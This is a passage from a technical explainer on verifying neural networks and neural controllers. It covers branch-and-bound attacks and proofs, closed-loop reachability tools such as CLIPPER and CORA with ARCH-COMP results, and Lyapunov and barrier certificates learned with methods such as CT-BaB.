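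A depth-first search follows one half of each split to the end before it returns to the other half, as the recursive procedure in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) does. Depth-first search needs little memory. After 30 successive splits it has at most 31 open regions, while a search that splits every region to the same depth could have a billion.

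A depth-first search may spend all its time in a part of the tree that contains no failure and leave the region with the lowest bound unopened. If the search then times out, the interval may still be wide.

### Branch-and-bound as an attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which uses branch-and-bound mainly to find failures of image classifiers. At each stage, BaB-Attack splits several neurons at once, bounds all the resulting regions together on a graphics processor, and keeps a limited number to split further. It picks these at random, favouring regions with lower bounds and excluding any that the bounds have proved safe. This lets it search deeply with some protection against following a single bad branch. Because it may drop a region that contains a failure, finding no failures doesn't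 prove that none exist. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that returning to the dropped regions could make the method complete, but this would usually take far too long.

BaB-Attack also uses near misses, which are images whose margin is positive but very small. If nearly all the near misses have a given neuron in the same state, it fixes that neuron to shrink the search inside a promising region. It also runs a local search around individual near misses, freeing the neurons whose states differ among the near misses, keeping the others fixed, and using a mixed-integer solver to look for a lower margin.

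The main test used six classifiers and 10,000 images for each. Three strong conventional attacks, two of them gradient attacks with 500 restarts, first broke 13,430 images in total. After α,β-CROWN had proved as many of the others robust as it could, 3,200 images had neither a known failure nor a proof. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave BaB-Attack and a mixed-integer solver up to an hour on each of these:

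| Classifier | Unresolved images | Broken by solver | Average time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| Digits B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| Colour images C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| Colour images D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| Colour images E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| Colour images F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |
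| Total | 3,200 | 56 | – | 88 | – |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images, or about 2.8 per cent. The three conventional attacks broke none, because the test excluded every image they had already broken. A fairer comparison is with six other attacks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran afterwards, the best of which broke seven. But the fast attacks had found more than 99 per cent of all the known failures, so BaB-Attack is worth its extra time mainly on cases where they have already failed.

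Most of the gain on Digits B came from the local search. Choosing regions at random produced adversarial examples for four images, and choosing them by their bounds produced adversarial examples for six. Adding the local search raised the number to 31, and the full method reached 32. None of the six networks controlled an agent, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a closed loop. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

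A planner can use the same kind of search to find good actions. *BaB-ND* (2024) applies branch-and-bound to robot motion planning, with a neural network that predicts each action's effect. A planner only needs a plan that works, so pruning with estimated bounds could still be useful. But an estimate that is too high might discard the best plan, and the search would no longer prove how close its plan is to the best. As with the learned bounds of Vyas and colleagues, a search for failures that pruned with such estimates couldn't prove that no failures exist.

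### A regret certificate for network controllers

Hè and colleagues claim a certificate for a search that doesn't compute bounds on regions at all. Their tool, ReGuard, looks for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than it could have done. Searching for the lowest performance would mostly turn up outages, in which every controller does badly. ReGuard instead maximises regret:

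R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e).

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, such as the bandwidth at each step, and J is the expected total reward. A second learned agent chooses the conditions. For Sage, the reference is the best of three standard algorithms (BBR, Cubic and NewReno) under the same conditions.

ReGuard's search found conditions in which Sage's average performance gap was 63.8 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent in random conditions and 1.7 per cent in normal ones. In one run, the bandwidth suddenly fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut the amount of data it allowed in transit and took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier level, while BBR took 0.05 seconds.

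The theorem says that the scenario ẽ returned by the search satisfies

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ(e*).

The term ε is how far the search falls short of the highest regret it could have measured. The term δ(e*) is how far the chosen reference falls short of the best one in the true worst scenario, e*. If both are small, the search has come close to the worst case. But the theorem assumes both terms, and Hè and colleagues don't prove a limit on either or give its value. In the appendix, they call the result conditional and don't claim that the learned search always meets its assumption. For any search, however poor, some value of ε makes the inequality true.

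Every tested scenario still gives a lower bound on the worst regret, because the search maximises regret. Similarly, any incumbent gives an upper bound on the smallest margin. If the network is random, even the lower bound on regret requires enough repeated runs to estimate the expected rewards.

The size of δ depends on which controllers are allowed as references. If only the three standard algorithms are allowed, running all three and choosing the best makes δ zero, apart from errors in measuring the rewards, but the regret then compares Sage only with those three. If any controller is allowed, δ is unknown.

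Limiting ε would require a certified upper bound on the regret over all permitted conditions. Branch-and-bound could provide one given a mathematical model of the controller and the network, but Hè and colleagues consider such a model impractical for Sage, which runs inside a real Linux system.

ReGuard also turns the failures it finds into rules that adjust Sage's actions in risky situations. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the average gap it could find fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent. The rules removed at least 90 per cent of the gap in scenarios from two other search methods, which is good evidence that they correct a general weakness. But the 3.8 per cent comes from the same kind of uncertified search, so worse conditions may still exist.

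## Bounding a policy over many steps

The bounds described so far cover a single pass through a network. To certify a policy in a closed loop, a verifier has to bound every decision in a run and every state those decisions can lead to. A loose bound early in the run widens the ranges that all later bounds start from.

### One problem with many copies of the policy

Akinwande and colleagues write the loop in discrete time, with steps of length δ:

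x(t+1) = x(t) + δ·[F(x(t)) + B·π(x(t)) + e(t)].

Here x(t) is the state at step t, F describes how the state changes without any action, π is the policy, B determines which state variables the action drives, and e(t) is a disturbance. Let g(x) be the safety margin at a single moment, which for the braking car is D − (10 + 1.4v). The worst case over T steps is then the solution of one optimisation problem:

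minimise the smallest of g(x(0)), …, g(x(T))

over all starting states x(0) and all permitted disturbances e(0), …, e(T−1), where every later state follows from the equation above.

Writing the loop out in this way is called unrolling. The result resembles a very deep network with T copies of the policy, joined by copies of the equations of motion. The policy copies share the same weights, but each receives a different input, so a neuron can be on at one step and off at the next. For the braking car, 50 copies of a 100-unit network contain 5,000 ReLUs.

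### Losing track of where a state came from

Most tools enclose the reachable set one step at a time instead of bounding the whole unrolled problem at once. Starting from a box that contains every possible state at step t, they compute a box for step t+1, discard everything else and repeat. The computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, but the discarded information can make the bounds too loose to be useful.

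In the one-variable system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, it lies within ±0.001 after 10 steps. A tool that computes the ranges of x and u separately and adds them as if they were unrelated gives a much wider bound. At the first step x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so the sum lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches ±57.7 after 10 steps. The bound is this loose because it includes cases where u pushes the state away from zero, which the real policy never does.

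Symbolic propagation avoids this by writing each state as a function of the starting state. The first step gives x(1) = x(0) − 0.5x(0) = 0.5x(0), and the tenth gives x(10) = x(0)/1024, which is exact.

For a real network, the formula has some error. If linear bound propagation proves that u always lies within 0.1 of −0.5x, then x(t+1) lies within 0.1 of 0.5x(t). Each step halves the error it inherits and adds at most 0.1, so the total never exceeds 0.2, and after 10 steps the state must lie within about ±0.2. That is far wider than ±0.001 but far narrower than ±57.7. In a loop that amplifies small differences, the inherited error would grow at each step instead of shrinking.

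Akinwande and colleagues use both approaches. Their stepwise method, which they call concrete reachability, bounds the policy and the equations of motion together within each step, so it would handle this example correctly. But it loses the relations between different state variables, and between one step and the next. Their symbolic method keeps these relations by carrying linear bounds back through all the steps to the starting state. It needs a range for every neuron and every state along the way, so they have to run the stepwise method first. It also takes more computation, because tracing each of 50 steps back to the start means passing through 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies of the policy instead of 50. They therefore use it only for the steps at which the stepwise bounds fail to prove the specification.

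### Why rotating sets grow

A stepwise method can lose precision even when it finds the tightest upright box around the possible states at every step. Suppose the state has two coordinates and the closed loop rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of possible states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. Each later step rotates the previous box and widens it by the same factor. After eight steps, every actual state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

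Shorter steps make this worse. If a full turn takes 100 steps, the final box is about 370 times too wide, and the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink. Tighter bounds on the network can't help, because each box is already the smallest one that fits.

This is called the wrapping effect, and *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) gives it as one reason useful guarantees are hard to compute over long horizons or from large starting sets. A tool can reduce the effect by using shapes that turn with the states, by keeping the states tied to their starting values, or by splitting the set into smaller pieces.

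### Ways to represent the reachable set

**Mixed-integer encodings** keep every relation between variables. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly bound the equations of motion above and below with piecewise-linear functions, and use binary variables to select the piece and to switch each ReLU on or off. A solver can then analyze the policy and its environment together. The number of binary variables grows with the size of the network and the number of steps, and the encoding needs a piecewise-linear policy, which rules out sigmoid and tanh units.

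**Taylor models** describe a state as a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain the error. In the example above, −0.5x + [−0.1, 0.1] is a Taylor model of the action. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how a tool that uses Taylor models follows a system in continuous time, where it must also enclose the motion between decisions. The tool approximates the motion by a polynomial and picks a candidate interval for the error. It then substitutes both into the integral form of the equations of motion, which gives a new error interval. If the new interval lies inside the candidate, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise the tool widens the candidate and repeats the check.

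Full polynomials become unwieldy as the number of variables grows. A cubic has up to 35 terms in 4 variables and up to 455 in 12. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, keeps only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones to run fast on graphics processors. They use it to train policies and plan robot movements, on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

A **zonotope** is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its vectors, so the result doesn't have to be enclosed in a new box. Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, also allow products of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. The list of vectors tends to grow at each step, and shortening it makes the set larger.

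Several tools use different methods for the policy and the environment. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and the environment with Taylor models, and joins the two symbolically. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes for the network. The tool immrax is very fast because it relies mainly on interval analysis and CROWN.

ReachLipBnB applies branch-and-bound to each step, but only for linear equations of motion. To find each side of the next enclosure, it splits the current one and bounds each piece with a Lipschitz constant. It computes this constant for the next state as a function of the current state, with the policy and environment combined. In the halving example that constant is 0.5, whereas adding separate constants for x and u would give 1.5.

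ReachLipBnB uses rotated rectangles to limit wrapping. It simulates some runs and aligns each rectangle with the directions in which the simulated states vary most. The simulations affect only the rectangle's orientation. The search bounds every side, so the result is sound whichever runs are simulated.

Entesari and colleagues tested it on a system with two state variables over five steps. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the number of branches from about 1,100 to 8,800, but the running time only from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. They also ran it on a quadrotor model with six state variables for 12 steps. The tolerance applies only to one step from the current rectangle, so reducing it to zero would still leave the wrapping error from every earlier step.

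### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the methods of open-loop verifiers to the unrolled loop. It bounds the policy with linear bound propagation, encloses the equations of motion in a form the same calculation can use, and then splits where the bounds are loose.

To enclose a nonlinear term, CLIPPER assigns a lower and an upper value to each point on a grid. Joining the lower values with flat pieces gives a surface that never rises above the true function, and joining the upper values gives one that never falls below it. Bound propagation needs a single linear function on each side, so CLIPPER picks a slope for the lower function and shifts it down until it lies on or below every lower value. It shifts the upper function up until it lies on or above every upper value. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes as α-CROWN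 does.

Take x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. The upper values can be the true ones, 0, 1 and 4. The lower values must be 0.25 less, because the straight pieces between the true values rise up to 0.25 above the curve. With slope 2 this gives

2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x,

and the lines are 1.25 apart. Splitting at x = 1 allows each half its own slope. Between 0 and 1 the lines become x − 0.25 and x, which are only 0.25 apart, and the other half improves by the same amount.

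The method also works on functions of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. A standard bound-propagation tool bounds the cosine and the product separately. On a model car, the separate bounds gave a reachable set 3.3 times smaller in volume at step 15, but took about 88 seconds instead of 12. CLIPPER's looser bounds therefore require more splitting.

CLIPPER can split a neuron, as an open-loop verifier does, or a state variable at any step. Suppose its bounds put the car's speed at step 15 between 1 and 2. It can create one branch for runs with a speed of at most 1.5 at that step and another for runs with a speed of at least 1.5, so every real run belongs to at least one branch. In each branch, CLIPPER recalculates the ranges for all later steps, starting from the smaller set. Splitting only the starting set is less direct, since most of the width of the range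 at step 15 may come from errors that built up over earlier steps.

The stored surfaces can be divided only along the grid. When a cut falls between two grid points, CLIPPER extends each part to the nearest grid line. The two parts overlap, which wastes some work but leaves no gap.

To choose a split, CLIPPER uses one backward pass to compute how strongly the final bound depends on each neuron and each state variable. It picks the neuron or variable with the largest gradient and splits its range, usually near the middle. The gradient allows both kinds of split to be compared, but it is only a rough estimate of how much a split will improve the bound.

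On the benchmarks below, CLIPPER never split a neuron. Most of the error came from the equations of motion. The model car's policy has 500 neurons, and only 7 were unstable in the first stepwise pass. These tests therefore don't show how well the joint search works when the policy is the harder part.

### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, which they converted from continuous to discrete time. Sampling found failures in four of them. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight and computed reachable sets for the four false ones. Times are in seconds:

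| Instance | Specification | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Holds | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating arm 1 | Holds | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 |
| Model car | Holds | 79.1 | 3,941 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | Holds | 3.5 | Unsupported | No proof |
| Navigation, standard policy | Holds | 865.1 | Unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust policy | Holds | 105.5 | Unsupported | 7.4 |
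| Quadrotor | Holds | No proof | Unsupported | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | Holds | No proof | Unsupported | No proof |
| Cart with rotating arm 2 | Fails | 0.3 | Unsupported | 17.3 |
| Cart with rotating arm 3 | Fails | 0.1 | Unsupported | 1.4 |
| Single pendulum | Fails | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | Fails | 14.6 | Unsupported | No set |

For the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, "holds" means only that sampling found no failure, because none of the six tools compared could prove either specification in discrete time.

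CLIPPER is much faster than OvertPoly on every instance both support, but CORA was 6 times as fast as CLIPPER on the model car, 3 times as fast on the standard navigation policy and 14 times as fast on the robust one. CORA also computed the smallest final set on six instances, and CLIPPER on two. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping explains CLIPPER's slower results, because the motion in all three cases rotates the reachable set and CLIPPER reports sets as axis-aligned boxes. CLIPPER did better on the airplane, which has 12 state variables, and on attitude control, which has six. They ran all the tools themselves, mostly with settings from the competition, but gave CORA a less precise setting on cruise control because the usual one crashed.

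They also tested whether splitting intermediate states helps. Both versions in the table stopped at 96 branches:

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time | Volume of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car | Any step | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Model car | Start only | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Start only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

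Intermediate splits make the final volumes 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller. Because the boxes have four and six dimensions, each side is only about 8 per cent shorter on average. The runs also took 25 and 15 per cent longer, and the version without intermediate splits could have used that time for more splits of its own. Intermediate splits look useful, but the gain on these two benchmarks is modest.

Using discrete time can change whether a specification holds, as well as how hard it is to check. The second and third cart specifications and the single pendulum specification fail in this test, although several tools prove them in continuous time. For the cart, the time step is a likely cause. The conversion assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. With half-second steps, this makes a freely swinging cart swing about 12 per cent wider each step, so the swing triples over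 ten steps, while a real cart's swing wouldn't grow.

No policy could satisfy the specification of the first cart instance as printed. It requires the cart to stay within 2 units of its rest position, and the appendix gives a step of one second. With the printed equations, a cart that starts at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65 reaches about −2.65 after three steps, before any command can affect its position. Five of the six tools still proved the specification, presumably because they ran a version with finer steps.

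Akinwande and colleagues also tested a policy that brakes a car using camera images. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and found neither a proof of safety nor a failure for 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. A braking-distance argument that ignores what the network does accounts for 1,105, and reachability analysis added very little. The other 2,752 cells remain unsettled, which suggests that current methods still mostly can't handle long runs with large image networks.

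### ARCH-COMP 2026 in continuous time

In the competition itself, the cars, aircraft and robots move in continuous time, and in most tools the policy updates its action at fixed intervals. Sasaki and colleagues report the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table leaves out the aircraft collision benchmark. Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the tool reported no result:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
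|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 50 | Proof, 3.2 | Proof, 2.9 | Proof, 0.1 | Proof, 0.5 |
| Cart 1 | 3 × 100 | 20 | Proof, 9.0 | Proof, 2.9 | – | Proof, 65.6 |
| Cart, sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 10 | Proof, 4.7 | Proof, 7.1 | Proof, 0.04 | Proof, 0.1 |
| Cart, tanh | 3 × 20 | 10 | Proof, 2.4 | Proof, 5.9 | Proof, 0.04 | Proof, 0.1 |
| Model car | 1 × 500 | 50 | Proof, 8.0 | Proof, 10.5 | – | Proof, 7.1 |
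| Single pendulum | 2 × 25 | 20 | Proof, 4.1 | Proof, 0.6 | Failure, 0.03 | Proof, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum A | Not given | 20 | Unknown | Proof, 67.3 | – | Proof, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum B | Not given | 20 | Failure, 5.6 | Failure, 1.2 | – | Failure, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 100, 100, 20 | 20 | Failure, 6.8 | Failure, 6.1 | – | Failure, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 30 | Proof, 5.2 | Proof, 3.2 | Unclear | Proof, 7.2 |
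| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 50 | Proof, 33.4 | Proof, 3,465.8 | – | Unknown |
| Docking | 2 × 256 | 40 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proof, 411.6 | Proof, 134.9 | – | No proof |
| Navigation, robust | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proof, 2.3 | Proof, 22.5 | Proof, 32.6 | Proof, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | Not given | 500 | Smaller set, 227.2 | Probably unknown | – | – |

Because immrax lets the policy update its action continuously, the failure it reports for the single pendulum doesn't contradict the other tools' results. For attitude control, the competition report's table lists an immrax failure, but its text describes a proof.

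Many of the proofs depend on splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided it into 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation task. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for the first cart and 72 for the double pendulum it proved safe. These splits formed fixed grids, whereas CORA split the starting set recursively on the standard navigation task.

Nobody proved the docking specification for the full starting set. The spacecraft may start 70 to 106 metres away in each of two directions, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches. CORA's simulations look stable, but the set it computes grows extremely large over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also small. In the worst starting corner the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a bound only 2 per cent too high prevents a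 proof. JuliaReach found a proof in 7.5 seconds with the range of starting speeds halved.

The cart-pole benchmark is hard because the policy acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40 per cent, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach reports an unknown result for a benchmark called "Balancing", which is probably the same one. JuliaReach had to shrink the quadrotor's starting set even further, to a hundredth of its width in six dimensions.

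All these policies are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The policy in the airplane benchmark has the most inputs and outputs, with 12 and 6. Open-loop verifiers can handle much larger networks. JuliaReach has become several times faster on some benchmarks since 2025, but Sasaki and colleagues describe the set of proofs, failures and unknown results as essentially the same.

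### How the pilot's choices decide the answer

Results on the aircraft collision benchmark can depend strongly on the constraint set. A policy called VerticalCAS advises a pilot once a second on how to avoid another aircraft. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten steps.

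An advisory doesn't fix exactly what the pilot does. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. With three choices at each of ten steps there could be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The specification covers all of them, but tools that can't handle so many may assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA's results under these two assumptions were:

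| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proof | Proof |
| −22.5 | Proof | Failure |
| −25.5 | Failure | Failure |
| −28.5 | Failure | Failure |

CROWN-Reach got the same eight answers, and JuliaReach, which tried only the middle acceleration, agreed on those four.

At −22.5, the two columns have the same policy and starting states and differ only in the pilot's behaviour. A hand calculation shows that the two cases are close. Suppose the policy tells the pilot to stop descending at once, and the aircraft start 129 feet apart. With the middle acceleration, 7g/24, the distance falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows. With g/4, it falls to 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 after three, which violates the specification. Calculations with the same assumption about the policy reproduce all eight of CORA's answers.

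Each failure under the worst acceleration also violates the full specification, because the rules permit that run. The proof at −19.5 doesn't extend to the full specification, because choosing the most dangerous acceleration at each step may not produce the most dangerous sequence. A different choice now could lead the policy to give worse advice later. Proving the full specification would require searching over all the pilot's permitted choices.

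## Proofs with no time limit

Each closed-loop proof so far covers a fixed number of steps, such as 50 decisions for the braking car. Such a proof cannot show that a policy stays safe forever, however many steps it covers. A certificate function can show this without unrolling the run. It assigns a number to each state, and if one step of the closed loop always moves that number in the right direction, the same argument applies to every later step. The verifier only has to bound one step, but for every state in a region.

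### Conditions on a single step

x⁺ is the state one step after x, with the policy in control. An equilibrium is a state that the loop never leaves, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A Lyapunov function V behaves like energy. It is 0 at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step.

It isn't enough for V to fall at every state in a box X, because a step could carry the system out of the box, where nobody has checked anything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore require that, for every x in X with V(x) < ρ,

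V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is also in X,

where κ is a small positive constant. If a run starts with V < ρ, its next state is in X and has a lower V, so the condition applies again. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its first value, which tends to 0, so the run converges to the equilibrium. The states in X with V < ρ form the proved region. It is part of the region of attraction, which contains every state from which the loop converges.

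Branch-and-bound needs a margin to minimise. One that works is

m(x) = max{ V(x) − ρ, min[ (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), d(x⁺) ] },

where d(x⁺) is the distance from x⁺ to the nearest side of X, counted as negative outside the box. The first term excuses states outside the proved region. The condition holds exactly when the minimum of m over X is at least 0. This formula contains one copy of the policy and two of V, however long the run lasts. The LSNC benchmark (for "Lyapunov-stable neural control") consists of problems of this kind, and it is the stability benchmark on which clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems.

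A barrier function h proves safety instead of convergence. It must be at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must satisfy

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some γ between 0 and 1. A run that starts with h ≥ 0 then keeps h ≥ 0 forever and never reaches an unsafe state, though it need not settle anywhere. This gives three minimisations: h over the starting states, −h over the unsafe states, and h(x⁺) − (1 − γ)h(x) over the states with h ≥ 0. The second minimum must be above 0 and the other two at least 0.

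In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues treat barrier and contraction conditions as the same kind of problem as the Lyapunov condition, and say that switching between them usually takes only a few lines of code. A contraction certificate shows that any two runs get closer under a suitable measure of distance, so the effect of a small initial difference dies out.

### Why the equilibrium is the hardest place

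At the equilibrium, x⁺ = x, so V can't decrease and the margin is exactly 0. A search that splits boxes may never finish in this case. Near the equilibrium, the margin is positive but tiny.

In a one-variable loop x⁺ = 0.4x with V = x², each step lowers V by x² − 0.16x². On an interval [a, b] with a ≥ 0, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound a² − 0.16b². When the search splits [0, 1] in half, the bound on [0.5, 1] is 0.09, so the search prunes that half. The bound on [0, 0.5] is −0.04, so the search splits again, and the same thing happens at half the scale. After ten splits only [0, 1/1024] is left, and its bound is still negative.

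Verifiers avoid this problem by proving a slightly weaker result. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In the example, excluding everything closer than 0.001 would end the search after ten splits. They point out that, under further conditions, this can show that the loop comes close to the equilibrium and stays near it, but not that it converges. One such condition is that no step from the excluded neighbourhood lands outside the proved region.

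Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, choose an excluded set that has its own guarantee. They work in continuous time, where V must have a negative rate of change along the motion, and they check this condition only on the ring c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. If V falls throughout the ring and no motion leaves through the sides of the box, every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. Even a very thin ring traps a run inside, because continuous motion can't jump over it, although a single step in discrete time could.

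Another option is to allow a small tolerance. The tutorial's example uses κ = 0.1 and accepts violations below 10⁻⁶, so the proof shows that V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the run stays in the region, V then falls to 10⁻⁵ or approaches it, which is close enough to zero for most purposes.

If the system has disturbances, the exclusion is unavoidable. Suppose a gust can shift x by up to 0.06 at each step of the same loop. Then |x⁺| can be as large as 0.4|x| + 0.06, which is less than |x| only when |x| > 0.1. Closer to the equilibrium, a gust can push the state away from it. Wei and colleagues, whose certificates allow for disturbances, exclude a ball around the equilibrium and prove that every run that starts in the proved region ends up in a bounded set around the equilibrium.

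### A violation refutes the certificate

If the search finds a state where V rises, V isn't a valid certificate, but the policy may still be good. Suppose the closed loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by 10 per cent. Every run spirals into the origin. The candidate V = x₁² + 10x₂² fails because from (1, 0) the state moves to (0.636, 0.636), and V rises from 1 to 4.45. But x₁² + x₂² falls by 19 per cent at every step, which proves convergence.

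Likewise, a state where a barrier h is positive, but negative one step later, may be unreachable from the starting set. To show that the policy itself fails, a tool must find a complete run that begins at a permitted start and either reaches an unsafe state or settles somewhere other than the equilibrium.

Wei and colleagues note that theorems guarantee a suitable Lyapunov function exists for systems with certain stability properties. But these theorems usually don't provide a way to construct the function, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

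### Learning from counterexamples

Since a violation only refutes the current certificate, the natural response is to train a better one. Most methods train the policy at the same time. This is called counterexample-guided learning, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version works as follows:

1. Train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller designed for a linear approximation of the system near its equilibrium.
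2. Train V to satisfy the conditions for that policy.
3. Train both together on sampled states, using gradient attacks to find new states where V fails to fall.
4. Run the verifier. If it finds violations, add them to the training data and return to step 3.

The first two steps are there because joint training from random networks often fails. The loop also changes the policy, so its final proof applies to the new policy, and the results below don't show how easy it is to certify an existing one.

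Shi and colleagues point out that this approach, which trains on individual states, removes the violations that attacks can find but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. Even if V falls everywhere, proving it can therefore take hours. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that verifying one policy for a drone that moves in a vertical plane took 8.9 hours.

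### Training on boxes

CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, trains on boxes as well as points. It cuts X into a grid of boxes and uses linear bound propagation to compute a certified upper bound on how badly any state in each box can violate the condition. It then adjusts the policy and V to lower that bound. After each pass through the data, it splits every box whose bound is still above 0, along whichever side gives the lowest training loss for the two halves. The boxes always cover X, and the hard parts of X get the most boxes. For the planar drone, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

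The training loss has two other parts. One uses a gradient attack inside each box to help remove obvious violations early. The other rewards a large proved region, because otherwise the network could satisfy the condition by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, leaving almost no states to check.

At the end of training, the bounds proved at least 94 per cent of the boxes on every system. α,β-CROWN then splits the rest until it has a full proof. It can start from the training boxes instead of from X, which shortens the CT-BaB times below. The earlier results are from Yang and colleagues, except the cart-pole result, which is from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu and colleagues, 2023). "Size" is an area or volume in the system's own units, so sizes are comparable only within a row.

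| System | State variables | Earlier size | Earlier time | CT-BaB size | CT-BaB time | Share of box X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, partly observed | 4 | 6.26 | 94 s | 12.2 | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037 | 2.2 min | 1.35 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | – | – | 47.0 | 16 s | 0.9% |
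| Planar drone | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar drone, partly observed | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the partly observed systems, the policy has to estimate the state, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables.

The last region has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but in eight dimensions it is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It fills just a thousandth of the box, partly because even the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 per cent of it.

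The proof for that system visited 2.7 billion regions. Without the training boxes as a starting point, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours, so the speedup over the earlier 8.9 hours depends on reusing them. Training took another two hours. Shi and colleagues say that CT-BaB often takes longer to train than the method of Yang and colleagues, although its total time was lower on this system, the largest.

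### Letting the region grow

CT-BaB can't prove a region larger than X, which someone has to choose in advance. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues lets the box grow during training. It relies on a theorem by Zubov about functions such as

W(x) = tanh( a · ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

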